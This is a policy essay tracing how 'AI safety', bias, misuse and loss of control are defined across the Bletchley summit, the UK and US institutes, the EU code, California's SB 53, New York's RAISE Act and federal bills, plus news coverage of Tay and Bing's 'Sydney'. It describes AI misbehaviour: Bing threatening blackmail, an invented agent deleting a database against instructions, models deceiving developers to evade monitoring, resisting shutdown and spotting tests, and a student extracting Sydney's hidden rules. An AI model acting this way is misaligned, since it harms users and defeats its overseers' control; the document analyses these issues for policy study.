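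The pairing of misuse and loss of control sorts harms by whether somebody intended them. This works for a hacker or a runaway system, but less well for a hiring model that has learned a company's old preference for men, where the harm may be unintended even though nobody has lost control of the model. The countries closed with a programme of shared research, testing and policy for frontier risks, but set out none for bias.

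### Harris's two meanings of "existential"

Kamala Harris, then the US vice president, spoke at the American embassy in London on 1 November, the day before she joined the summit. *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023) begins with AI-enabled cyberattacks and "AI-formulated bio-weapons", which people call existential threats because they could endanger humanity's existence. It then turns to threats that were already causing harm and that, "to many people, also feel existential".

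She asked whether it is not existential for an old man when a faulty algorithm throws him off his healthcare plan, for a woman when her abusive partner threatens her with faked explicit photographs, or for a young father's family when he is wrongly imprisoned because of biased face recognition. These are cases of malfunction, misuse and bias respectively. She added that a flood of disinformation might be existential for democracy. She concluded that AI safety had to address the "full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals.

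Harris used "existential" to mean both human extinction and the ruin of one person's life. This let her claim some of the urgency of extinction for victims whom the summit's organisers had left to other meetings. She also called the catastrophic threats profound "without question" and said they demanded global action, so she was not dismissing them as a distraction. But the more kinds of harm the word covers, the less it helps anyone choose a remedy. Accuracy tests and a quick appeal would help a wrongly imprisoned man, but they would not stop somebody from making a biological weapon.

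She also never mentioned systems that escape human control, though they were one of the summit's two main subjects. Both of the threats to humanity in her spectrum seem to involve people using AI as a weapon.

### What the institutes were first supposed to do

In the same speech, Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute, which would write "rigorous standards to test the safety of AI models for public use". Those standards ought to cover bias under the definition she had just given, though she did not list the institute's tasks. She also announced that ten philanthropies had committed an initial $200 million to work outside the institute, with aims that included workers' rights and preventing discrimination.

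The British government opened its own institute the next day. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, this made an existing team, the Frontier AI Taskforce, permanent. The team had earlier been called the Foundation Model Taskforce, according to *National Institutions for AI Safety*, a newsletter from the American nonprofit Center for AI Safety, so "AI Safety Institute" was its third name.

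The fullest account of its first remit is *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023), a paper that the technology secretary presented to Parliament. It gives the institute the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI", and four areas in which to test models:

- "Dual-use capabilities" meant abilities that would help malicious people, for example with cybercrime, disinformation, or biological and chemical science.
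- "Societal impacts" included psychological effects, privacy, manipulation, damage to democracy, "biased outputs and reasoning" and "systemic discrimination".
- "System safety and security" meant how well a developer's safeguards held up against people trying to break them.
- "Loss of control" meant abilities such as deceiving operators, self-copying, and adapting when people try to intervene.

The department said the institute's staff might run some of the societal tests after a model's release, using usage data and incident reports, and build on research by outside bodies such as the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society. They might also develop ways to check training data for bias. Officials expected the four areas to expand as the department's institute grew.

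So the government included bias in the work of the institute it launched as the summit closed, although it had just left bias out of the summit's focus. Bias was an awkward fit, because an organisation that exists to prevent surprise has little reason to study a harm that people have known about for years. The department itself described the societal harms as "existing harms caused by current systems". The institute was also not a regulator, so it could measure a model's bias and publish the result but was not responsible for decisions about release.

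In a progress report after almost eight months of operation, counting its time as a taskforce, the AI Safety Institute announced that Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, would direct its societal work. The institute had 23 technical researchers by then and had begun to test models for harmful capabilities before their release. It did not say in the announcement how much of the societal work was about bias rather than, say, manipulation.

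### London replaces "safety" with "security"

Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government elected in July 2024, renamed the institute the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the UK government's press release that day, said the name reflected a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. These are all forms of misuse. The institute would also run a criminal misuse team jointly with the Home Office, which would work on AI-made images of child abuse, among other subjects.

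The release also contained the sentence that drew most criticism: the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The reference to freedom of speech is odd, because the 2023 remit had never mentioned it. The pairing suggests that ministers were thinking of arguments about the opinions a chatbot may express, rather than face recognition errors that lead to wrongful imprisonment. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) used similar terms in *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament, writing that the team's work did not centre on freedom of speech or "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination".

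Kyle also maintained that little had changed. In Munich he promised that the institute's work "won't change", and he told Parliament that the new name reflected priorities the team had "always" had. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, agreed that the focus had been on security from the start. This is wrong about the published remit, which included biased outputs and systemic discrimination, but it may accurately describe how the staff had spent their time. If so, the government was giving up a plan to study bias more than an active programme, and the announcement mattered mostly as a signal.

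Kyle said his department addressed bias elsewhere, through a scheme called the Fairness Innovation Challenge and through work on checking that organisations adopt AI responsibly. Kyle (2025) repeated this in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science and technology committee, and argued that the change brought the institute "into line with public expectations".

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute disagreed. In The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, he said he was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut attention to bias from the AI Security Institute's scope, and that it was unclear whether any serious plan for such harms remained. In a longer version of his statement, in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, he called the narrowing "out of step with what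 the public wants". He and Kyle both cited the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, Birtwistle for its finding that AI can amplify social and political biases, and Kyle for its warning that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users.

That warning kept loss of control within the institute's scope under the new name. Without it, a reader of the press release could have concluded that the institute would now study only misuse by criminals, terrorists and hostile states.

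### Washington removes it too

On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that national security had been a guise for "censorship and regulations" for too long. The statement uses the word "safety" only in the institute's old name.

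The department said CAISI would make voluntary agreements with developers and test their models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also assess the AI systems of America's adversaries, look for back doors in them, and represent the country abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The department's list of tasks includes neither bias nor loss of control. Unlike the British, Lutnick did not say the centre would stop working on bias, and when he complained about "censorship", he did not say which of the old institute's standards he meant.

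Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a post for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and competition with other countries. MacKenzie has a point, since the testing stayed in the same agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. But Carvao is right that the priorities changed, because an institute concerned mainly with safety would have no reason to protect American companies from foreign rules.

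### What the institutes work on in 2026

Britain's AI Security Institute now belongs to the Cabinet Office, and loss of control has become a large part of its work. The examples of research areas on its website include cyber misuse, the strength of developers' safeguards, alignment, the oversight of systems that may be misaligned, and the ability of models to copy themselves or evade control. They do not include bias. Some of the institute's older societal work continues under the headings "human influence" and "societal resilience", and it has published a large study of AI persuasion in the journal *Science*.

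The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (October 2026) announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models and, with the National Cyber Security Centre, planning how to respond to serious incidents involving AI agents. Ministers were considering changes to a cybersecurity bill to protect hospitals and utilities from threats including "AI loss of control risk, where autonomous AI systems evade human oversight".

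On 29 November the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, who quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day. The institute's scientists believed, with high uncertainty, that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), Burnham also told the committee that there had been more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The main worries were again misuse and loss of control, the subjects of the Bletchley summit.

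American policy in 2026 has concentrated on hacking. In August, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the Trump administration had settled the details of voluntary tests of models' hacking abilities, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. Cybersecurity is also the first of the "demonstrable risks" on CAISI's list. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the White House had not published the framework, so the details of the tests are hard to judge from outside.

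A test of hacking ability helps assess the risk of both misuse and loss of control, because a model that cannot break into a network will not do so for a criminal or on its own. The test does not show whether a model that can break in would do so without being asked. The headline on Rozen's story still used the label "AI safety tests", so at least one newsroom applied the old label to a much smaller set of harms than Harris had.

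### Why bias lost its place

The table shows where each government text put the three harms.

| Text | Misuse | Loss of control | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK government summit guide, October 2023 | in focus | in focus | left to other bodies |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | frontier risk | frontier risk | listed apart from safety |
| Harris, November 2023 | included | not mentioned | included |
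| Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, November 2023 | included | included | included |
| Kyle, February 2025 | included | included | left to other parts of his department |
| US Department of Commerce, June 2025 | included | not mentioned | not mentioned |

The shared label arguably gave bias a place it would not otherwise have had, and in Britain this is partly true. The institute grew out of a taskforce on frontier models, and the government had just declared that bias was best dealt with elsewhere, so an "Institute for Frontier Model Testing" could easily have left bias out of its work. Under the name "safety", including bias was natural and took little effort. But the summit also had "safety" in its name and left bias out, so officials could include bias under that label but did not have to. Other parts of government also dealt with bias, but the institute had a team of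 scientists who tested models before release, and a scheme that funds fairness projects is a poor substitute for that.

The other reading is that the label made bias easy to remove from the institute's work. Kyle announced the change at a conference and made his statement to Parliament ten days later. The 2023 paper had left the institute free to adjust its activities within its mission, which did not mention bias. The institute could drop bias and remain largely intact because it still worked on misuse and loss of control. If a separate institute had handled AI and discrimination, a minister would have had to close it or give it a new subject, and either would have been harder to present as no change.

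A separate institute might still have fared worse, at least in the United States, because an administration that objected to "censorship" would have noticed the word "discrimination" in an office's name sooner than in a line of a testing plan.

Politics is a better explanation than either reading for why both changes came in 2025. A new US president had taken office in January, and Lutnick acted under his direction. Loss of control was dropped from the list of tasks along with bias. If the most frightening harm under the label had crowded out the others, loss of control should have stayed. The remaining risks were weapons and hacking, which matter most to people who work on national security.

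The change of governing party explains less in Britain. Conservative ministers were already leaving bias to other bodies in October 2023, and Kyle, from Labour, gave much the same reason for doing so. Security politics is a better explanation. Kyle made the announcement at a security conference and told Onwurah that the AI capabilities most relevant to national security had shown a clear upward trend for 18 months. That trend justifies expanding security testing, but not announcing that bias is excluded. The mention of free speech is the best clue to that decision, because it resembles the complaint about censorship that Lutnick made four months later. British ministers may have wanted to reassure Washington, or voters at home with the same complaint, but none of their statements confirms either motive.

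On this evidence, bias was probably dropped for political reasons, and the shared label made it easier to drop. The British case gives little support to the idea that fear of future catastrophe pushed out concern for present harm, because the work that Kyle added in 2025, on fraud and images of child abuse, was about crimes that people were already committing.

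## How official reports and laws classify the risks

A minister can change what "AI safety" covers with a press release, but people drafting a law that imposes fines have to specify which events count, and "rogue" is of little use for that. Most drafters write "loss of control" instead, which sounds more exact, but its meaning varies nearly as much. One text reserves it for machines that people may never control again, while another applies it to any system that disobeys an instruction.

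An invented incident helps show the differences. A furniture shop asks an AI agent running on one of the most powerful models to clear out old records. The manager tells it to leave the customer database alone, but it deletes the database anyway. The shop loses three weeks of orders. Nobody gets hurt, and nobody at the shop or the developer wanted this to happen.

### "Rogue AIs" as one category of four

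*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts risks by cause and gives "rogue AIs" their own chapter. "Malicious use" is intentional, an "AI race" between companies or armies is structural, and "organizational risks", such as an accident at a careless laboratory, are accidental. With "rogue AIs", described as "systems that pursue goals against our interests", the cause is internal to the system. The chapter describes four ways this could happen. A system might exploit a flawed measure of success, its goals might drift as it adapts, it might seek power as a means to another end, or it might deceive people into thinking they control it. "Rogue AIs" here refers to misalignment, with loss of control as the feared result.

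The categories overlap, though. The chapter on malicious use discusses people who "intentionally create rogue AIs" and gives ChaosGPT as its example. A month after GPT-4 came out, an open-source project turned it into an agent with instructions to "destroy humanity", and the agent compiled research on nuclear weapons and sent tweets. Hendrycks and colleagues call such a system rogue, but it was doing what its makers asked, so this was misuse. Classifying it by cause makes sense, because their remedies for malicious use, such as restricting access to dangerous models, differ from the technical research they want on rogue AIs. But this classification leaves people who build rogue AIs on purpose out of the "rogue AIs" chapter.

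The "rogue AIs" chapter also includes a case of bias. Healthcare companies had used software to identify patients who needed extra care, and the software used past medical costs to measure how ill each patient was. Less money was spent on black patients than on white patients with the same needs, so the software rated a white patient and a much sicker black patient as equally at risk. It identified fewer than half of the black patients it should have. Hendrycks and colleagues present this as an early case of a system exploiting a flawed measure, which they fear far more powerful systems could also do.

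That is a good argument for studying the two harms together, since in both somebody chose a target that only approximated what they wanted. It is a weaker argument for using the same remedies. The companies could have corrected the software by having it predict illness instead of cost, without waiting for research on how to control machines smarter than people.

### Bias and loss of control as "malfunctions"

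The evidence review that governments initiated at the Bletchley summit uses broader headings. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) divided the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks (effects of widespread use, such as job losses). The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* kept these headings and put reliability issues, bias and loss of control under "malfunctions", because all three can happen even when "users have no intention to cause harm". The heading therefore covers a chatbot that gives false legal advice, a language model that responds differently to African American English, and possible human extinction.

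"Malfunction" is an odd name for some of these risks, because a misaligned system may work very well. The 2025 edition itself reports mathematical findings that a system may be unable to satisfy every definition of fairness at once, so somebody has to choose among them, which is different from repairing a fault. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a critical response to that edition, similarly distinguishes reliability from safety, though it treats the two as connected. For example, a system that reliably cuts a water utility's electricity bill can still leave homes without water.

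The 2025 edition gave bias about eight pages under the shared heading, compared with ten for loss of control and four for reliability. Bengio and colleagues dropped bias from the 2026 edition, along with privacy, copyright and environmental effects, because they narrowed the whole review to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. They cited the Bletchley Declaration's emphasis on frontier risks and referred readers to a United Nations scientific panel for the broader concerns. Bias still appears in a table of reliability failures, which gives "inaccurate and biased medical information" as an example of hallucination.

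Fear of catastrophe may have influenced the new scope, but the 2026 edition still covers present harms such as scams, faked intimate images and emotional dependence on chatbots. Britain's AI Security Institute, whose remit no longer included bias, provided part of the secretariat. That is weak evidence that the institute shaped the scope, because the writers had full discretion over the content.

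The 2026 edition also defined loss of control more sharply. In the 2025 edition, a scenario qualified only if there was no clear path to regaining control. The 2026 chapter on the subject requires that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". It distinguishes such scenarios from "current instances of AI behaving in unintended or undesirable ways", for which it refers readers to the section on reliability.

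In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a philosophy professor, "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you". Hendrycks and colleagues used this to introduce their chapter on rogue AIs. The 2025 edition quoted it in the section on loss of control, as a case of misalignment in an existing system. Under the 2026 scheme it would instead be classified as a reliability problem.

### The European code

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security applies to the most capable models. It names four risks that developers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, which it describes as people no longer being able to reliably direct,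 modify or shut down a model. A risk can be on the list whether or not anyone intends harm, so developers must assess and reduce both misuse and misalignment.

The code ranks discrimination below the four risks. It tells developers to look for further risks, and non-discrimination is among the matters they should consider, so a developer has some room to conclude that its model poses no such risk on the scale the code covers. The AI Act handles discrimination more directly in its separate rules for high-risk systems, such as those employers use to choose staff. That division is easier to defend than the one at Bletchley, because a binding law covers the harm that the code ranks lower.

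Developers who follow the code must also report serious incidents, by a deadline that depends more on the type of damage than on the type of failure. The first report is due within two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death, and fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights.

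### California and New York

California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025. Its findings, as they stand in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the text, mention "catastrophic risks from both malicious uses and malfunctions", which are two of the international report's three headings. The operative definitions are much narrower. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable risk that a single incident involving a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things:

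- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade "the control of its frontier developer or user".

Evading control is the closest concept in the definitions to "rogue", but the word itself doesn't appear in them and came from journalists. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*, a news summary of the bill, listed "several groups concerned that AI can go rogue and harm people" among the bill's supporters.

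The drafters handled intent by asking whether an act would have been theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human", which avoids having to prove that a program meant to steal. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told senators in September 2026 that the need to prove intent could limit the use of hacking laws against AI agents, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). But theft and murder depend on what the human was thinking, so somebody will still have to decide what the hypothetical human was thinking.

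California's SB 53 requires developers to report each "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm: tampering with or theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this. It counts even if no one is hurt, provided that the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

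A press release from the California State Senate left out the condition about injury when it gave "loss of model control" as an example of what companies would have to report. An analysis for the California Legislature records that amendments reduced some categories of incident "to those that actually result in harm". From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised annual figures on the incidents it has reviewed. Because of the injury condition, a model that copied itself onto outside servers and hurt nobody might not appear in those figures, unless it had also deceived its developer. The official count could therefore look reassuringly low because of how the law is drafted, even if newspapers report many AI systems "going rogue".

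Large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The summaries are confidential and assess only what could happen.

New York began with a broader law and ended with one close to California's. The legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. In a New York State Senate press release, *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, the bill's backers quoted the 2025 international report on job losses, AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and "society losing control over general-purpose AI". The quotation comes from a paragraph on risks for which evidence is still emerging. The preceding paragraph lists harms that are already well established, including biased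 outputs. The choice is reasonable for a bill about frontier models, but it shows how a report covering both established and emerging risks could supply lawmakers with only the emerging ones.

The June version focused on "critical harm", and TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* gives the threshold as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or $1 billion in damage, through a weapon of mass destruction or crimes a model commits autonomously. According to the law firm Willkie (2025), developers could not deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm, and they had to disclose each "safety incident" within 72 hours. A frontier model acting on its own, other than at a user's request, counted as a safety incident if its behavior showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody was injured.

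Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on condition of changes, complaining that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, bring it into line with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amending bill, on the New York State Senate website, repeals the whole article and replaces it. IRMI, an insurance publisher, lists four things that a report of a critical safety incident must contain, and they are the same as in SB 53. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final act keeps the 72-hour deadline, lowers the fines and requires no outside audits. From January 2027, New York will therefore receive incident reports sooner than California,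 but probably about fewer kinds of incident than its legislature first wanted.

Both laws may also be temporary. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post on the proposed federal FRONTIER Act, reports that the bill would override SB 53 and the RAISE Act on transparency, audits and incident reporting.

### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

On the day SB 53 became law, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a federal bill with the opposite approach to definitions. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which Blumenthal was still promoting a year later, would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy to estimate how likely each advanced system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". That term covers:

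- a loss-of-control scenario;
- a risk of weaponization by a foreign adversary, a terrorist organisation or another enemy of the US government;
- a threat to critical infrastructure;
- "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets";
- "scheming behavior", meaning that a system deceives its designers or operators;
- an attempt at any of these.

The definition of a loss-of-control scenario is just as broad. It covers a system that resists shutdown, but also one that merely "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming" or "operates beyond the scope intended". Only the last item in the definition, a catch-all for unpredictable behaviour, mentions harm to humanity. Each of the other items is complete without that phrase, although a lawyer could argue that it should apply to them too. On the plain reading, a chatbot that answers in French after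 a request for English is a loss-of-control scenario, though Bengio and colleagues are unlikely to consider it a risk.

Developers would have to take part in the programme and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Anyone who deployed an advanced system without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill does not set a pass mark or require incident reporting after release. Daniel Ho of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI thinks such reporting is essential. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* quotes him as saying that testing before deployment "is important, but it is not enough".

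A single programme could measure some of these harms much better than others. Disobedience and scheming are properties of a model, so a tester can give the model a task with an incentive to break a rule and count how often it does. This is getting harder because, as Bengio and colleagues report, models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. For weaponization, testers can measure how much a model helps with a cyberattack or with making a pathogen, and how easily they can get round its safeguards, which the bill specifically calls for them to attempt. Intelligence agencies and security auditors would have to judge whether a foreign government will steal the model.

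Threats to infrastructure depend on where customers install the system, and threats to civil liberties depend even more on the customer. A laboratory can detect one form of bias by checking whether face recognition makes more errors on darker skin, but a police force with a perfectly accurate system might damage civil liberties more than one whose system keeps failing. The bill does not name bias or discrimination.

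Labour markets are the hardest to fit in. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* classed them as a systemic risk because the harm comes from widespread deployment rather than from the abilities of one model. It cites a study which found that, four months after ChatGPT's release, writing jobs on an online marketplace had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings there by 5.2%. No test before the model's release could have produced those figures, because they depended on the decisions of thousands of clients. An economist in the Department of Energy could track them afterwards, but that would not be testing, and it would be hard to attribute a share of the lost earnings to each developer's model.

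So the programme could test for loss of control and dangerous abilities, but could at best commission research on the other risks. The senators may have expected this. A memo from their offices, which PYMNTS quotes from Axios, gave only "loss-of-control scenarios and weaponization by adversaries" as examples of adverse incidents. If the department reported only what it could score, it would probably leave out jobs and civil liberties, even though the label formally includes them. The bill partly guards against this by requiring a yearly plan for Congress with evaluations of whether the tested systems threaten labour markets, civil liberties and humanity's existence, so a failure to assess jobs would at least be visible.

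A June 2026 House bill from Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would require developers to notify the Department of Commerce of dangerous incidents within seven days, including attempts by a model to evade human oversight, according to PYMNTS. The draft text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), also covers near misses in which only luck prevented harm, such as "the absence of capability or intent on the part of a user". A developer who found that its model would have helped build a weapon would therefore have to report it, even if the person asking was harmless.

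### What each text makes of the deleted database

The table compares the texts and applies them to the furniture shop.

| Text | Harms named | Does intent matter? | Duty that follows | Deleted database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023 | malicious use, AI race, organisational accidents, rogue AIs | yes, it separates malicious use from the rest | none | too small, except as a warning sign |
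| *International AI Safety Report*, 2025 | malicious use; malfunctions, including bias and loss of control; systemic risks | yes, it separates malicious use from malfunctions | none | reliability issue, perhaps misalignment |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2026 | the same headings, without bias | yes, as in 2025 | none | reliability issue |
| EU code, 2025 | weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control; others to consider | no | assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents | possibly |
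| SB 53, 2025 | help with weapons, autonomous crime, evading control | only through the comparison with human crimes | publish safety plans, report within 15 days | no |
| RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | close to SB 53 | close to SB 53 | publish safety plans, report within 72 hours | almost certainly not |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, 2025 | loss of control, scheming, weaponization, infrastructure, civil liberties, competition, jobs | no, though weaponization needs an enemy | submit to federal testing | yes, but nobody has to report it |

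Hendrycks and colleagues' classification would depend on why the agent deleted the records. If the developer had rushed the product out, the deletion would be a minor organisational accident. If the agent had learned that fewer records meant a higher score, the deletion would resemble the flawed measures in their chapter on rogue AIs. It is far from a catastrophe in either case. Under both international editions, it would be a reliability issue. It might also count as misalignment under the 2025 definition, which includes any tendency to act against human intentions. It would not be loss of control under either edition, because the manager can switch the agent off.

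The European code could cover the shop's case indirectly. Losing three weeks of sofa orders is probably not "serious" harm to property. But a customer database contains personal data, and European law treats the accidental destruction of personal data as a breach. If regulators saw the breach as a failure to protect a fundamental right, and traced it to the model, the developer might have 15 days to report it.

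The shop's loss is far below the damage threshold of about $1 billion in California's SB 53. The law counts "intangible property", so a database could qualify, although a fall in a company's share price would not, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. If the agent told the manager that the database was intact, it would be deceiving the customer, whereas the law covers deception of the developer. If the database belonged to a hospital and a patient died for lack of records, the case would depend on whether the developer or the hospital had lost control of the model. SB 53 does not define loss of control, so a developer could argue that an agent that ignores one instruction and stops at the next is still under control. New York's amended act would presumably lead to the same argument, although its reporting deadline is shorter.

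Only the Hawley–Blumenthal bill plainly covers the original incident, because the agent acted contrary to its instructions. The bill would not help the shop, which would have to rely on its contract or on product liability law, the subject of a separate bill that Hawley announced in September 2026. But it would have the Department of Energy test for events like the deletion. This would be easy to test, because officials could build a copy of the shop's system, give the agent the same instruction a thousand times and count the deletions.

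A published finding that a model produced "loss-of-control scenarios" in 4% of tests could mean that the model was careless with files or that it resisted attempts to shut it down. Developers, customers and legislators would need to respond differently to each. The bill lists the different behaviours separately, so the department could report a figure for each, but the bill does not require it to.

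## News stories of AI "going rogue", 2016 to spring 2026

Reporters, unlike people who draft laws, can write that an AI "went rogue" without defining the phrase. Between 2016 and spring 2026, reporters and commentators used it for a chatbot that repeated racist messages, a search engine that told a journalist it loved him, a drone attack that never took place, and a coding agent that deleted a company's data. The phrase fits the later stories better because some agents in 2026 acted against explicit instructions. By then, readers had been seeing it for ten years in stories that showed little evidence of disobedience.

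### Tay, a chatbot that repeated what people told it

In March 2016, Microsoft put Tay, a chatbot that imitated a teenage girl, on Twitter. *Tay the Racist Chatbot* (Scherer, 2016), a post for the Future of Life Institute, quotes its tagline: "The more you talk the smarter Tay gets." People soon sent it anti-Semitic and other hateful messages, and it learned to post similar ones. When a user wrote "feminism is cancer", Tay replied with the same words. Microsoft shut it down the next day. *Microsoft apologies for racist, sexist chatbot*, a news agency story on the website of the Australian broadcaster SBS, opens by describing Tay as a program "influenced by malicious users" that "went rogue on Twitter with a sexist and racist tirade".

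Microsoft built its chatbot Tay to learn from the people who talked to it, and it did. Peter Lee, the company's vice-president of research, blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people", which makes it a case of misuse. He also admitted "a critical oversight for this specific attack", so it was partly a malfunction of the safeguards. Microsoft said it would bring Tay back only if its engineers could stop users from influencing it in this way. That is a sensible security fix for a chatbot that users manipulated, but it would not be a sensible response to a machine that had rebelled.

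The story also presents bigotry as a kind of rebellion, which hides the role of the users who typed it and the developers who let a public chatbot learn from them. It may also mislead readers about bias in general. Tay's outburst ended when Microsoft switched the program off. Nobody would call a lending program rogue for making the same biased decisions every working day, although it may do far more damage.

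The SBS headline was better than the opening sentence because it named the company first and described the chatbot as "racist, sexist" instead of rogue. Scherer asked directly who was responsible, but even that question ended with the words "when a machine learns to be evil".

### Bing's "Sydney"

In February 2023 Microsoft let a group of testers use a new version of its search engine, Bing, with a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's technology. Marvin von Hagen, a German student, got the chatbot to reveal its confidential code name, Sydney, and what looked like its list of rules. Other testers had stranger conversations. At the end of the month the American public radio network NPR broadcast a report on them, *How Microsoft's experiment in artificial intelligence tech backfired* (Allyn, 2023). The presenter, Leila Fadel, introduced the report with the words "Microsoft's chatbot has gone rogue"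 and said the chatbot was professing love, calling people ugly and spreading false information.

The false information was clearly a malfunction. According to *Bing Unbound*, a roundup of the exchanges, a user asked for showtimes for an *Avatar* film released in December 2022, and the chatbot insisted that the film wasn't showing yet because it was still February 2022. The insults and declarations of love are harder to classify. WHYY's *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’* (2023), a written version of the NPR story, reports that the chatbot compared Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin. It told Kevin Roose of the *New York Times* that he did not really love his spouse. It also threatened to blackmail a philosophy professor. Safety reviews later classified that threat variously as rogue AI, misalignment and unreliability.

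Microsoft treated all this as a product fault that users had helped bring out. In *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post on the first week of testing, the company said that chats of 15 or more questions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone. These explanations don't obviously account for Roose's conversation. When he changed the subject by asking for help buying a rake, the chatbot gave him sound advice before writing "I just want to love you". But a chatbot bases each reply on the conversation so far, so the earlier talk of love could still have influenced the later replies.

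Connor Leahy, who ran the AI safety company Conjecture, saw the chatbot's behavior as misalignment. In Time's *Bing's AI Is Threatening Users. That’s No Laughing Matter* (2023), he called Sydney "a warning shot", a system that was "clearly not doing what we want it to do". His warning was mainly about its successors, which he predicted would be better at manipulating people. Von Hagen, whom the chatbot had called a potential threat, told Time that he did not feel at risk, because it could do so little. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, blamed Microsoft instead and told NPR that this was not a responsible way to release a product to so many people.

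These accounts are compatible. If a chatbot threatens people after a long conversation, its training has not fully produced the behaviour its developers wanted, and the company should have found that out before the testers did. But the accounts lead to different remedies. Microsoft limited the number of consecutive questions on a topic. This was quick and inexpensive, but it would do nothing about the more capable systems that worried Leahy. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice-president, said the bad cases were "a handful" among as many as a million testers.

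*Bing Unbound* uses "rogue" more carefully than anything else in this coverage. It describes a chatbot that "spoke like a classic Hollywood rogue AI", which refers to the style of the text without claiming that anything had escaped. The chatbot may have written this way because developers train chatbots on vast amounts of internet text, including many stories about machines that threaten people.

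### The drone attack that never happened

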